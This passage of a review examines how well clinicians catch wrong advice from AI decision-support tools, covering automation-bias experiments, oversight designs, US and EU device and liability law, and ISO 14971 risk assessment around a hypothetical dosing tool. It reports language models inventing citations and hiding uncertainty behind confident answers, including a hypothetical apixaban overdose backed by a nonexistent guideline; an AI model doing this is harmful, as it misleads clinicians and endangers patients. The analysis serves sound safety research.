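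Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so these figures do not prove that the citations misled anyone. Doctors who already believed the answer may have judged its citations more generously, despite instructions to rate them separately. Either way, a doctor who finds a citation supportive has less protection against wrong advice than they probably think.

An explanation helps a doctor catch an error mainly when it includes something the doctor can check against another source. For the dosing tool, "clearance 64 mL/min, from a creatinine of 1.1 taken yesterday at 7 a.m." would point the doctor to fault B, while "dose adjusted for kidney function" would sound just as reasonable but hide the fault. Greengrass similarly calls for explanations that show the evidence for and against a recommendation and any missing information.

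### Forming a judgement first

Doctors' judgement stays independent if they write down an answer before seeing the system's. The main evidence that this changes behaviour is the small experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI tool less often when they answered first, whether or not the tool was right.

Recording an answer before seeing the advice is not enough by itself to prevent errors. Doctors did so in every case in the experiments by Festor and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues, yet some still accepted extreme doses or abandoned correct answers. The step may have prevented other errors, but this can't be determined because neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

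In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians' average scores differed by only three points depending on whether they or the AI answered first. *AI Consilium* notes that both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources. But the trial measured overall diagnostic performance, so the groups could have had similar averages even if they differed in how often they accepted wrong suggestions or rejected good ones.

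Some tools make suggestions before doctors can write down their own answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice-based system that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient. The system may already have influenced the doctor's questions by the time they know enough to form an independent view. A hospital that wants doctors to judge first would have to delay the suggestions, which would lose much of the benefit of having them during the consultation.

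For the dosing tool, a short version may be enough. Before opening the recommendation, the doctor could note the latest creatinine and whether the kidneys are getting better or worse. That is quicker than calculating a dose and would expose fault B.

### Displayed uncertainty

If a system shows how certain it is, doctors can concentrate on the advice most likely to be wrong. A trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests this idea with 72 AI-trained physicians and six written cases. According to the study description on Syfrah, half of the recommendations contain deliberate errors. One group first sees how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, and then sees a coloured confidence signal (such as red for low confidence) next to each recommendation. The other group sees only the recommendations.

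This design tests the accuracy figure and the colours together, so it cannot show which caused any effect. If most wrong recommendations are red, the trial measures how doctors respond to a good signal, and hospitals would still need a system that can produce one. Geduk and colleagues' models could not have provided such a signal, because their stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers when they were given a misleading expert opinion.

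Even a fairly good warning signal can do harm if doctors become less careful when it is absent. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and doctors without a signal catch 60 of them. A signal then marks 60 of the wrong recommendations red, along with 90 correct ones. If doctors catch 90% of the wrong recommendations marked red and 30% of the other 40, they catch 66 in total. But if they catch only 10% of the unmarked errors, the total is 58, fewer than without the signal. A trial of such a display therefore has to count the errors that doctors miss among the unmarked recommendations.

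Greengrass makes the related objection that a confidence display that doesn't account for missing data may reassure doctors without improving their judgement. In fault B, the dosing tool could correctly display full confidence in its calculation. Showing that the creatinine result was a day old would be more useful, because the doctor could act on that.

### Forced pauses

A forced pause makes the doctor stop before accepting a recommendation, for example to wait briefly or answer a question. It is meant to interrupt a quick decision so that the doctor can look for evidence against it. Greengrass proposes that the system prompt a pause only when the risk of error is higher, as in an unusual case or a hurried decision. He offers this framework as a guide for future research, not as the result of a trial.

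The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 38 of the 560 assessments they made with AI help (about 7%), wrong advice led the expert to abandon a correct judgement. This share was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were less accurate under time pressure. The 7% is based on all 560 assessments, including those with correct advice, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice.

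Doctors also accepted wrong advice when they had plenty of time. Participants in Qazi and colleagues' study had more than 12 minutes per case, and those in the intensive care simulation had no time limit. A pause alone would therefore probably not prevent most of these errors, and how the doctor uses the extra time matters more.

Susanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 102 participants in which people accepted inaccurate prescribing advice even though they had guidelines to check it against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A useful pause would therefore make one important check easy, for example by showing the latest creatinine and its sampling time and asking the doctor to confirm that the tool used it.

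Doctors may learn to click through the pause, as they do with many warnings. Making pauses rare would help, but some errors would then appear without a pause. To choose when to pause, the system has to predict when its advice is risky. As with displayed uncertainty, it may be least able to do this when it lacks the crucial fact.

### Training on known failures

Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of general AI training. Because all participants had received the training, the trial does not show whether it reduced the damage. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with the same limitation on this question, since all 60 doctors had been trained.

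General training may be too broad to help with a particular tool. A doctor may know that language models invent references but not that the hospital's dosing tool uses the most recent creatinine in the record, however old it is. Susanto and colleagues recommend teaching doctors which inputs a tool does and doesn't use, and how incorrect use could harm patients. Teaching doctors how a tool tends to fail gives them something specific to look for and need not take long.

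Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limitations and legal position might have stopped the nurse from persuading the two junior doctors, but they did not test this. Kim and colleagues' survey gives some reason for caution, because additional information about the tool made no measurable difference to doctors' confidence. But that information described the tool, and doctors may need practice with actual failures to change how they check the tool's advice.

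*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot in a specially built web application. To find out whether such exercises help people detect wrong advice, researchers would have to randomly assign students or doctors to them and later give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They would also have to count how often participants reject correct advice, because a course that shows only AI failures might teach doctors to distrust everything.

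### What experience protects against

Festor and colleagues summarise earlier research in medical imaging, including 2021 work by Gaube and colleagues, as showing that the effect of AI advice depends on its quality and on the user's expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports figures from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

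| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that watched only those cases would not have noticed how much the less experienced radiologists depended on the suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group did clearly better than the others, but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

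*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study with 20 radiology residents, also reports a strong protective effect of more advanced training (odds ratio 0.09), but acknowledges that such a large effect from so few residents needs confirmation. Another limitation is that the residents read descriptions of scans instead of the scans.

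In the intensive care simulation, seniority made little difference to how often doctors stopped unsafe doses. Juniors stopped 79% and seniors 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. (These figures are slightly inconsistent with the overall rate of 83%, which should lie between them.) Even a junior intensive care doctor can recognise an extreme overdose, so experience helps less here than in reading a difficult mammogram.

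The juniors also asked for help more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for the seniors. If asking for help counts as catching the error, the juniors did as well as the seniors, at 94% and 91%. This protection depends on having someone to ask, so Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors should perhaps use some tools only when a senior colleague is available.

Experience helps most when the doctor can see from the case itself that the advice is wrong. It is no substitute for a laboratory result the doctor has not seen. A consultant may suspect sooner than a junior doctor that a septic patient's kidneys are failing, and so be more likely to look for a new creatinine value, but both have to open the record to find it.

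### From the experiment to a busy ward

Wrong advice was much more common in these experiments than it should be on a ward. It made up a third of the recommendations in the intensive care simulation, half of those given to one group in Qazi and colleagues' trial, and 30% of the last 40 mammogram suggestions. Doctors who see so many errors may become suspicious and catch more of them. On a ward where a tool is right for weeks at a time, they could easily stop checking. The measured detection rates may therefore overestimate how often doctors catch errors in everyday use, although none of these experiments tested the same errors at different frequencies.

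Other differences between experiments and clinical practice could lead experiments to overstate or understate the risk from wrong advice. Susanto and colleagues point out that doctors who know they are in a study may try harder than usual, but may take less care because no patient can come to harm. On a ward, interruptions and other patients compete for a doctor's attention. But an experiment with a single decision leaves out the nurse and the pharmacist, who may still stop a wrong dose.

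The task in Festor and colleagues' study was also unusual. Intensive care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. They seldom choose an exact hourly dose, so they may have had less practice judging one than judging their usual orders. Choosing an antibiotic dose, as in the running example, is a more familiar decision, but the patient's response takes much longer to appear.

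Evidence from real clinics is still scarce and does not directly measure whether clinicians notice wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted consultations. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not. The two groups also did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors in its output, so the trial cannot show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

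None of these experiments provides a detection rate for an outdated creatinine value or a dose that is slightly too low, so a hospital introducing a dosing tool should not assume its doctors will stop 83% of wrong doses.

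## What device law and liability law ask of the clinician's review

The law relies on the clinician's review even though no one knows how often it catches everyday errors. In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation partly because clinicians can examine the basis for its advice. European law regulates most such software whether or not anyone can review it, and the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight. If a wrong dose harms a patient, a court may have to decide whether the doctor should have noticed the error.

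### The four US criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Makers can sell such software without the FDA's clearance or approval. According to the FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued on 6 January, a decision-support function must meet four criteria to qualify:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
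2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

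The guidance is not binding, and makers can choose another approach that satisfies the statute. After notice and a period for comment, the government can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The rule on images and signals excludes software that reads mammograms or looks for blood clots on scans from the exemption. A single laboratory result counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose sensor counts as a pattern. Cases in between are harder to classify. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of blood tests over 24 hours is a device, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt. That panel includes creatinine, so a dosing tool that used one creatinine result a day would probably pass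 this test.

The FDA interprets "recommendations" as options for the clinician to consider. A ranked list of treatments qualifies, but a single specific treatment or diagnosis normally does not. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption because the FDA can change its policy without a change in the law.

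The FDA gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another example is software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The concession would not cover the second product if it predicted that such an event would happen within the next 24 hours.

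The dosing tool proposes one dose. When a patient's kidney function is stable, the cefepime label gives one schedule for his clearance and type of infection, so the maker could argue that only this schedule is appropriate. The argument is much weaker when his creatinine has just doubled, because 4 g and 2 g a day are both defensible. A tool that listed both schedules, with the clearance each one assumes, would fit the criterion better and would show the doctor that the clearance estimate is uncertain.

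### Independent review of the basis

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician the following information in plain language:

- what the product is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs and of what quality
- how its developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
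- the relevant facts about the patient at hand, including unknowns such as missing values

The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether its patients resemble their own. The study results should show them where the algorithm performs poorly or where nobody has tested it. The FDA makes the same recommendations for complex and proprietary software, so a maker who keeps the basis of the advice secret will find it hard to claim the exemption. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians with information and suggests putting the most relevant first.

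Two of the FDA's examples show how much depends on disclosure. Both products give a health professional a list of options for non-urgent decisions.

| | Treatment options for kidney failure | Follow-up options after a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clearly identified, with quality requirements | Not adequately disclosed |
| Basis of the advice | Named practice guidelines and the studies behind them | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, with too little detail about the data |
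| Information about this patient | How the patient's data match the guideline's criteria, and which expected data are missing | Nothing about which variables influenced the advice |
| Status | Exempt | Regulated as a device |

The mammography software works from the written report, so the rule on images does not apply. It misses the exemption only because the clinician cannot see enough of the basis for its recommendations. Its maker could presumably qualify by disclosing more, without changing the recommendations themselves. The criterion therefore tests whether clinicians can review the advice, and a product that meets it can be less accurate than one that does not.

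How well these disclosures would expose the dosing tool's faults depends on how detailed they are. In another exempt example, software for patients with chronic lung disease shows the date it measured their daily steps and the number of days with missing data. A dosing tool that followed this example would show the time of the blood sample, which would help the doctor find fault B. But the FDA's general recommendations do not specifically mention dates, so a maker could display a creatinine of 1.1 without a time and believe it had identified the input.

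Fault C, the dose that is 12% too low for one group, would appear in the disclosures only if the maker had tested that group separately. A maker who had done so would probably have corrected the tool.

### Why urgent decisions fail the criterion

According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. Urgency also makes automation bias worse. Software that detects sepsis or a stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if it clearly displays the basis for the alarm.

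Earlier guidance treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. The FDA moved urgency to the fourth criterion on 6 January and deleted a leftover reference on 29 January. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed. The concession for single recommendations does not help makers of urgent software either, because it applies only if the software meets the other criteria.

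Covington points out that the FDA still does not define "time-critical", and an article in the National Law Review notes that the term could cover many situations in health care. The FDA's examples give only a rough idea of what it means. A tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements is time-critical, but one that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant is not. The FDA does not specify how far ahead the heart failure tool predicts.

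Ranji takes a more permissive view in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, where even fairly specific advice for acutely ill patients may fall outside device regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the sepsis alarm, but it could be true of decisions that can wait a few hours, such as choosing intravenous fluids based on a daily blood test.

The maker of a cefepime dosing tool could argue that its advice is not time-critical, because the adjustment starts only with the second dose. On the most intensive schedule, that dose comes eight hours after the first, which leaves the clinician time to look up the latest creatinine. The FDA might disagree for a patient with sepsis.

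### The dispute over the exemption

The statutory test depends on what the software is intended to enable. The statute does not require the maker to show that clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, or that they find errors when they do. The FDA says only that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases".

Supporters of a broader exemption think an informed clinician is enough protection. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, writes in an article published by the think tank AEI that the policy in those years was not to regulate tools that explained their recommendations or gave information without recommending a treatment. In September 2022 the FDA narrowed the exemption, citing automation bias and urgent decisions. Healthcare Dive reports that Gottlieb wants the FDA to return to the older interpretation. He has an interest in the outcome as a partner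 in a venture capital firm and a board member of the health technology companies Illumina and Tempus AI.

Reason Foundation, a US policy organisation, goes further in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). It wants a binding rule that also exempts urgent tools, including those that detect sepsis, as long as clinicians keep the authority to review the advice. It argues that makers now weaken their products to avoid regulation. For example, a maker might show an unranked list of treatments even though its software could warn of a 20% to 30% chance of sepsis within 24 hours. This argument is serious because weaker advice can also harm patients. But the 2026 guidance already accepts ranked lists, so the argument now applies mainly to urgent warnings.

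Critics doubt that the review takes place. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many generative tools to reach clinics without FDA vetting under the new guidance. They write that a human checks the output of such tools "at least in theory". They also think explainable output is not enough, and that researchers still have to find out how much information clinicians need, when they need it and in what form. For instance, a long list of diagnoses could hide the important one or lead to unnecessary tests.

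Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that language models fail the criterion in substance for three reasons:

- The real basis of an answer is a series of probability calculations that no clinician can inspect.
- A citation may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim.
- The model usually presents one confident answer and hides how uncertain it is.

The first reason is weaker than Xu suggests, because the FDA asks for the general method, the data, the study results and the relevant facts about the patient, not a trace of every calculation. A language model that quotes the right guideline passage could satisfy that list even though its computation stays hidden. The problem with citations is more serious, because a clinician would have to open every source to find a false one. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, doctors who thought a citation supported a wrong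 answer usually gave up their own correct answer.

Some software may also escape regulation without giving clinicians a proper way to review its output. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes NarxCare, which calculates a proprietary risk score for patients who may receive opioid painkillers. NarxCare has not gone through the FDA's premarket review, although its users may be unable to examine the basis of the score. The paper also mentions growing reports of patients who were refused pain treatment because of their scores.

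The critics have the better evidence on whether review works, since doctors in experiments accepted wrong advice even when they had time and sources to check it. But this does not show that the FDA should regulate every tool. A simple rule-based reminder may prevent more harm than it causes, and the cost of device approval could keep it off the market. A smaller change would be to routinely test the usability of exempt software that recommends treatment, and to include wrong recommendations in those tests.

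The Reason Foundation also looks beyond the individual clinician. It proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers disclose the software's inputs and limitations, hospitals test it locally and train their staff, and clinicians report incidents.

### European device law

European law has no exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review. *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective* explains that until 2017 hospitals could use decision-support systems without a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) then expanded the definition of a medical device to include them. Products in Class II or higher need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation designated to assess devices.

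Under the older EU rules, the Court of Justice had already held in *Snitem and Philips France* that software may be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. But the FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of software that can be exempt. A product may therefore need a notified body's approval in Germany but no approval in the United States.

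Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software by how much harm a wrong decision could do. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Too much or too little cefepime can do serious harm, so a notified body might put the dosing tool in Class IIb or III.

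Like the US criteria, European law relies on the maker's stated purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives it. This is a weakness because, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, the software's practical influence depends on how people behave. A maker can describe a tool as informative while doctors on a busy ward follow almost everything it proposes.

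### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. The Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people. A dosing tool that applies the Cockcroft-Gault formula would therefore probably fall under the MDR alone, while one that used a learned model would fall under both laws.

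Article 14 mainly concerns the maker, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
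- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant to the system's purpose. For a dosing tool with a learned model, this could make the hospital responsible for a laboratory connection that keeps supplying yesterday's creatinine result.

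The FDA treats automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions as a device, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that doctors be able to remain aware of it. That is a modest requirement. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, even doctors trained in AI did worse when its advice was flawed.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, criticise Article 14 for making the doctor a supervisor without explaining in detail how to supervise. They imagine a clinic whose new system is faster and more accurate than its doctors. The clinic asks the doctors only to approve or flag the system's suggestions, and gives them more patients because reviewing takes less time. The doctors then have so little time that most probably accept whatever the system suggests.

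A clinic might appear to comply with the AI Act because its trained doctors have the authority to override every output, even if they lack the time to check them. Article 26 does not mention time, although the support it requires arguably includes enough time to check. To know whether oversight worked, a regulator would have to look at the doctors' workload as well as their training certificates.

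These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that the high-risk duties should not apply directly to medical devices. If that proposal becomes law, oversight requirements for these devices would have to come mainly through device legislation.

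### When the doctor is liable

Device law aims to prevent harm, while liability law determines who pays after harm occurs. Giorgetti and colleagues explain that a doctor's liability usually depends on fault, so a court asks whether the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care. The AI Act does not settle whether a doctor met that standard, but a law that names the doctor as supervisor makes it easier to blame the doctor for an error that went undetected.

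In ZEKO's reading of German law, a doctor is not liable for a defect in a certified system that due care could not have revealed. The duty to check for plausibility therefore does not make the doctor responsible for every fault in the software. This rule also gives doctors a reason to prefer certified products, since a doctor who asks a general chatbot about a dose could not rely on the same protection in the same way.

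The table applies ZEKO's reading to the three faults in the dosing tool, assuming the tool is certified. The cases are invented, so no court has ruled on them.

| Fault | Could due care have revealed it? | Who might be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A: wrong unit | Yes, if the screen showed a creatinine of 97 mg/dL | The doctor, and whoever caused the mismatch |
| B: yesterday's creatinine | Probably, if today's result was in the record | The doctor, and perhaps the maker if the screen hid the sampling time |
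| C: dose 12% too low for one group | No | The maker |

Fault B is the difficult case because a court would have to decide whether a careful doctor opens the laboratory record before every cefepime order or may trust a certified tool to use the latest value. The answer could depend on how quickly the patient's condition was changing and how many orders the hospital required the doctor to sign in an hour.

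Giorgetti and colleagues warn that doctors could become a "liability sponge" (a term from Elish and Hwang), taking the blame for mistakes that the system's maker or the hospital could have prevented. Several parties can be liable in one case, but the person who signed the order may still bear more than a fair share.

In the United States, the learned intermediary doctrine can have a similar effect. The doctrine, which comes from drug lawsuits, requires a manufacturer to warn the prescribing doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor can judge the risks. Xu thinks the doctrine fits language models badly, because a doctor is in a worse position than the developer to detect a fluent answer with invented evidence.

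Xu illustrates this with an invented patient aged 82 who weighs 58 kg, has a creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL and needs the blood thinner apixaban. A language model recommends 5 mg twice a day and cites guideline text that does not exist. The doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed. The label calls for 2.5 mg if a patient meets at least two of three conditions, and this patient meets all three: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL.

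The example does not support Xu's argument very well. All three values are in the record and the dosing rule is on the label, so the doctor could have found the error without checking the invented citation. By ZEKO's standard, due care would probably have revealed it. A stronger example would be an error that the doctor could not detect using ordinary sources at the bedside.

Xu proposes more broadly that liability should depend on how independently a system operates in practice, whatever its official classification. In another hypothetical case, a chatbot assesses suicide risk, and clinicians review its output only above a certain risk level. They have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" results over the past year. Xu would consider treating such a system as almost autonomous and shifting liability towards the developer. The rule that nobody has to review low-risk results is much better evidence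 that human review is missing than the acceptance rate is. The acceptance rate alone would not justify either step, because clinicians should accept nearly all results if nearly all are correct.

### When the maker is liable

The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, as Xu notes. This makes the revised Product Liability Directive more important, because it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

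Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A dosing tool that a hospital bought earlier generally stays under the old rules.

Liability under the directive is strict, so a patient does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that harm occurred and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

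A maker cannot defeat a patient's claim simply by arguing that the doctor's review should have caught the error. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause the harm, that mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient. The maker may still try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law.

Fault C would fairly clearly be a defect, because the tool calculates wrongly. Fault B is less clear. The tool calculates correctly, but a court could find it defective if it accepts old values without warning, since makers can foresee that laboratory results will sometimes arrive late.

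Strict liability still does little about small errors. A patient whose infection worsened on 3.5 g of cefepime a day would have to show that 4 g would probably have prevented it. Most of the patients affected would never learn that their dose was too low. The error could harm many people without leading to a successful claim.

### What German doctors have asked for

The German Medical Assembly (Deutscher Ärztetag), the annual meeting of delegates from the country's medical chambers, has adopted two resolutions on these questions, although both documents are still headed as motions. The resolutions express the profession's position and do not change the law.

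The board of the Bundesärztekammer proposed *Anforderungen an den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz im Gesundheitswesen aus ärztlicher Sicht* (2025), and the Assembly adopted it with amendments by 201 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the resolution, final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must stay with the doctor. Medical training must continue to teach the skills needed to check AI results for plausibility, so that doctors do not lose these skills by relying on software. The resolution also treats the use of established AI methods as part of a doctor's duty of care if the methods meet the medical standard. It opposes using AI to increase doctors' workload, as happens in Giorgetti and colleagues' imagined clinic.

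In May 2026 the Assembly adopted *Ärztliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz von KI* (Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues, 2026), a motion by ten delegates, by 208 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. It calls on lawmakers to require that a doctor review and release every medical decision with direct consequences for diagnosis or treatment. The more serious the consequences, the more traceable the system would have to be. ZEKO instead asks doctors to check more carefully when a system is less traceable. The motion would put more of the burden on makers, because a system too opaque for its purpose would not gain approval.

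The 2026 resolution also demands that the law clearly divide liability between makers, operators and users, and that doctors not be liable for malfunctions or errors caused by the system. Rubenbauer and colleagues make no exception for errors that a careful doctor would have noticed, although ZEKO's reading does. Taken literally, their wording would mean that if the tool misread a unit and a doctor signed a dose based on a creatinine of 97 mg/dL, the doctor would have a duty to review the dose but no liability for missing the error. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting only doctors who carried out a reasonable check, and by requiring hospitals to give them the time and information for it.

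## Risk assessment and the protection credited to the clinician's check

The maker of a dosing tool has to estimate in advance how many wrong doses will reach patients and how much harm they will do. This estimate depends heavily on how many errors the maker assumes doctors will stop, a number that is easy to overestimate.

### The steps of ISO 14971

Makers usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. The current edition (ISO, 2019) sets out how to identify hazards and how to estimate and evaluate the risks they create. ISO confirmed this edition in March 2025.

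Van Vroonhoven, who heads the working group behind ISO 14971, says in the guide *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that the maker first writes down the intended use, including the patients, users and setting. The maker also lists reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the maker did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. This can include a user's failure to act. Doctors will predictably sign some doses without opening the laboratory record, so the maker should include this in the assessment.

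The next step is to identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as a sharp edge or a radiation source. With software, the hazard is usually wrong, late or missing information, according to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) document *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). A hazard becomes a hazardous situation when a patient is exposed to it, and harm is the injury that may follow.

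The table shows a possible entry for fault B, in which the dosing tool uses yesterday's creatinine. The ratings are illustrative.

| Step | Entry for fault B |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A creatinine result that no longer reflects the patient's kidney function |
| Sequence of events | The kidneys get worse, the tool uses yesterday's result, and the doctor signs the proposed dose |
| Hazardous situation | The patient receives 6 g of cefepime a day, more than his kidneys can clear |
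| Harm | Confusion, seizures or coma |
| Severity | Critical, on a scale of minor, major, critical and fatal |
| Probability before further controls | Occasional, on a scale from improbable to frequent |
| Controls | A limit on the age of the result, the sampling time next to the dose, and an instruction to look for newer results |
| Residual risk | Still critical but now remote, if tests show that the controls work |

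The same hazard can also lead to the opposite situation if the patient's kidneys recover overnight. Yesterday's result then produces a dose that is too low, and his infection may get worse. Van Vroonhoven recommends assessing such situations as separate risks. The maker should also consider milder harms, because temporary confusion may be so much more common than coma that it is the larger risk overall.

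Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The maker can split the probability into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. In fault B, P1 is the chance that a patient receives the excessive dose, and P2 is the chance that this dose causes harm, such as a seizure. The doctor's check can lower P1 but not P2, because an overdose that gets past the doctor is just as dangerous as it would be without the check.

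P1 is hard to estimate for software. IMDRF says experts disagree on how to calculate the probability of a software failure, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the other factors. For fault B, the maker would assume that the tool uses an old result, then estimate how often the patient's kidney function has changed and how often the doctor fails to notice. This makes the assumption about the doctor much more visible. The companion guidance from ISO (2020) also has a section on risks whose probability cannot be estimated.

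The maker then compares each risk with criteria for acceptable risk, which follow a policy set by senior management. If the risk is too high, the maker adds controls and must verify both that they are in place and that they work. If a control is an instruction in the manual telling doctors to review the dose, the maker needs evidence beyond the instruction itself that it leads doctors to catch errors.

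The risk that remains after these controls is the residual risk. If it is still too high and further controls are not feasible, the maker can weigh it against the tool's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh it, the maker has to change the tool, restrict its use or abandon it. For example, the maker could restrict the dosing tool's use by excluding patients whose kidney function is changing quickly.

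Finally, the maker considers all the residual risks together, since many small risks can add up to a large one. Van Vroonhoven also warns about relying on a single control for two independent risks. The doctor's check is often such a control. An assessment could list it against a wrong unit, an old result, an allergy and a mix-up of patients, with a high detection rate for each, even though the same doctor has to look for all four in the same two minutes.

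In June 2026, ISO (2026) published additional guidance on medical devices that use machine learning. The British edition, BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, covers risks such as biased training data, poor explainability and performance that declines over time. The guidance excludes devices that use large language models, so their makers have to rely on the general standard.

### Why an attentive user ranks low

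ISO 14971 puts the ways of controlling a risk in order of preference:

1. **Safe design.** The maker designs the device so that the hazardous situation cannot occur.
2. **Protective measures.** The maker adds safeguards such as barriers or alarms.
3. **Information for safety.** The maker gives users warnings and instructions. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* includes training here.

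For fault B, a safer design would request the latest released creatinine result from the laboratory's system for every calculation instead of using a stored copy. The calculation could still be wrong if the patient's kidney function had worsened since the last blood sample, so the maker might add a protective measure that blocks the calculation when the sample is too old. An instruction to check the sampling time would come last.

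The doctor's check depends mostly on the third kind of control, instructions, because the maker can ask for the check but cannot build it into the product. Unlike a block on old samples, which works the same way at any hour, an instruction works only if the doctor has read it, remembers it and has time to follow it.

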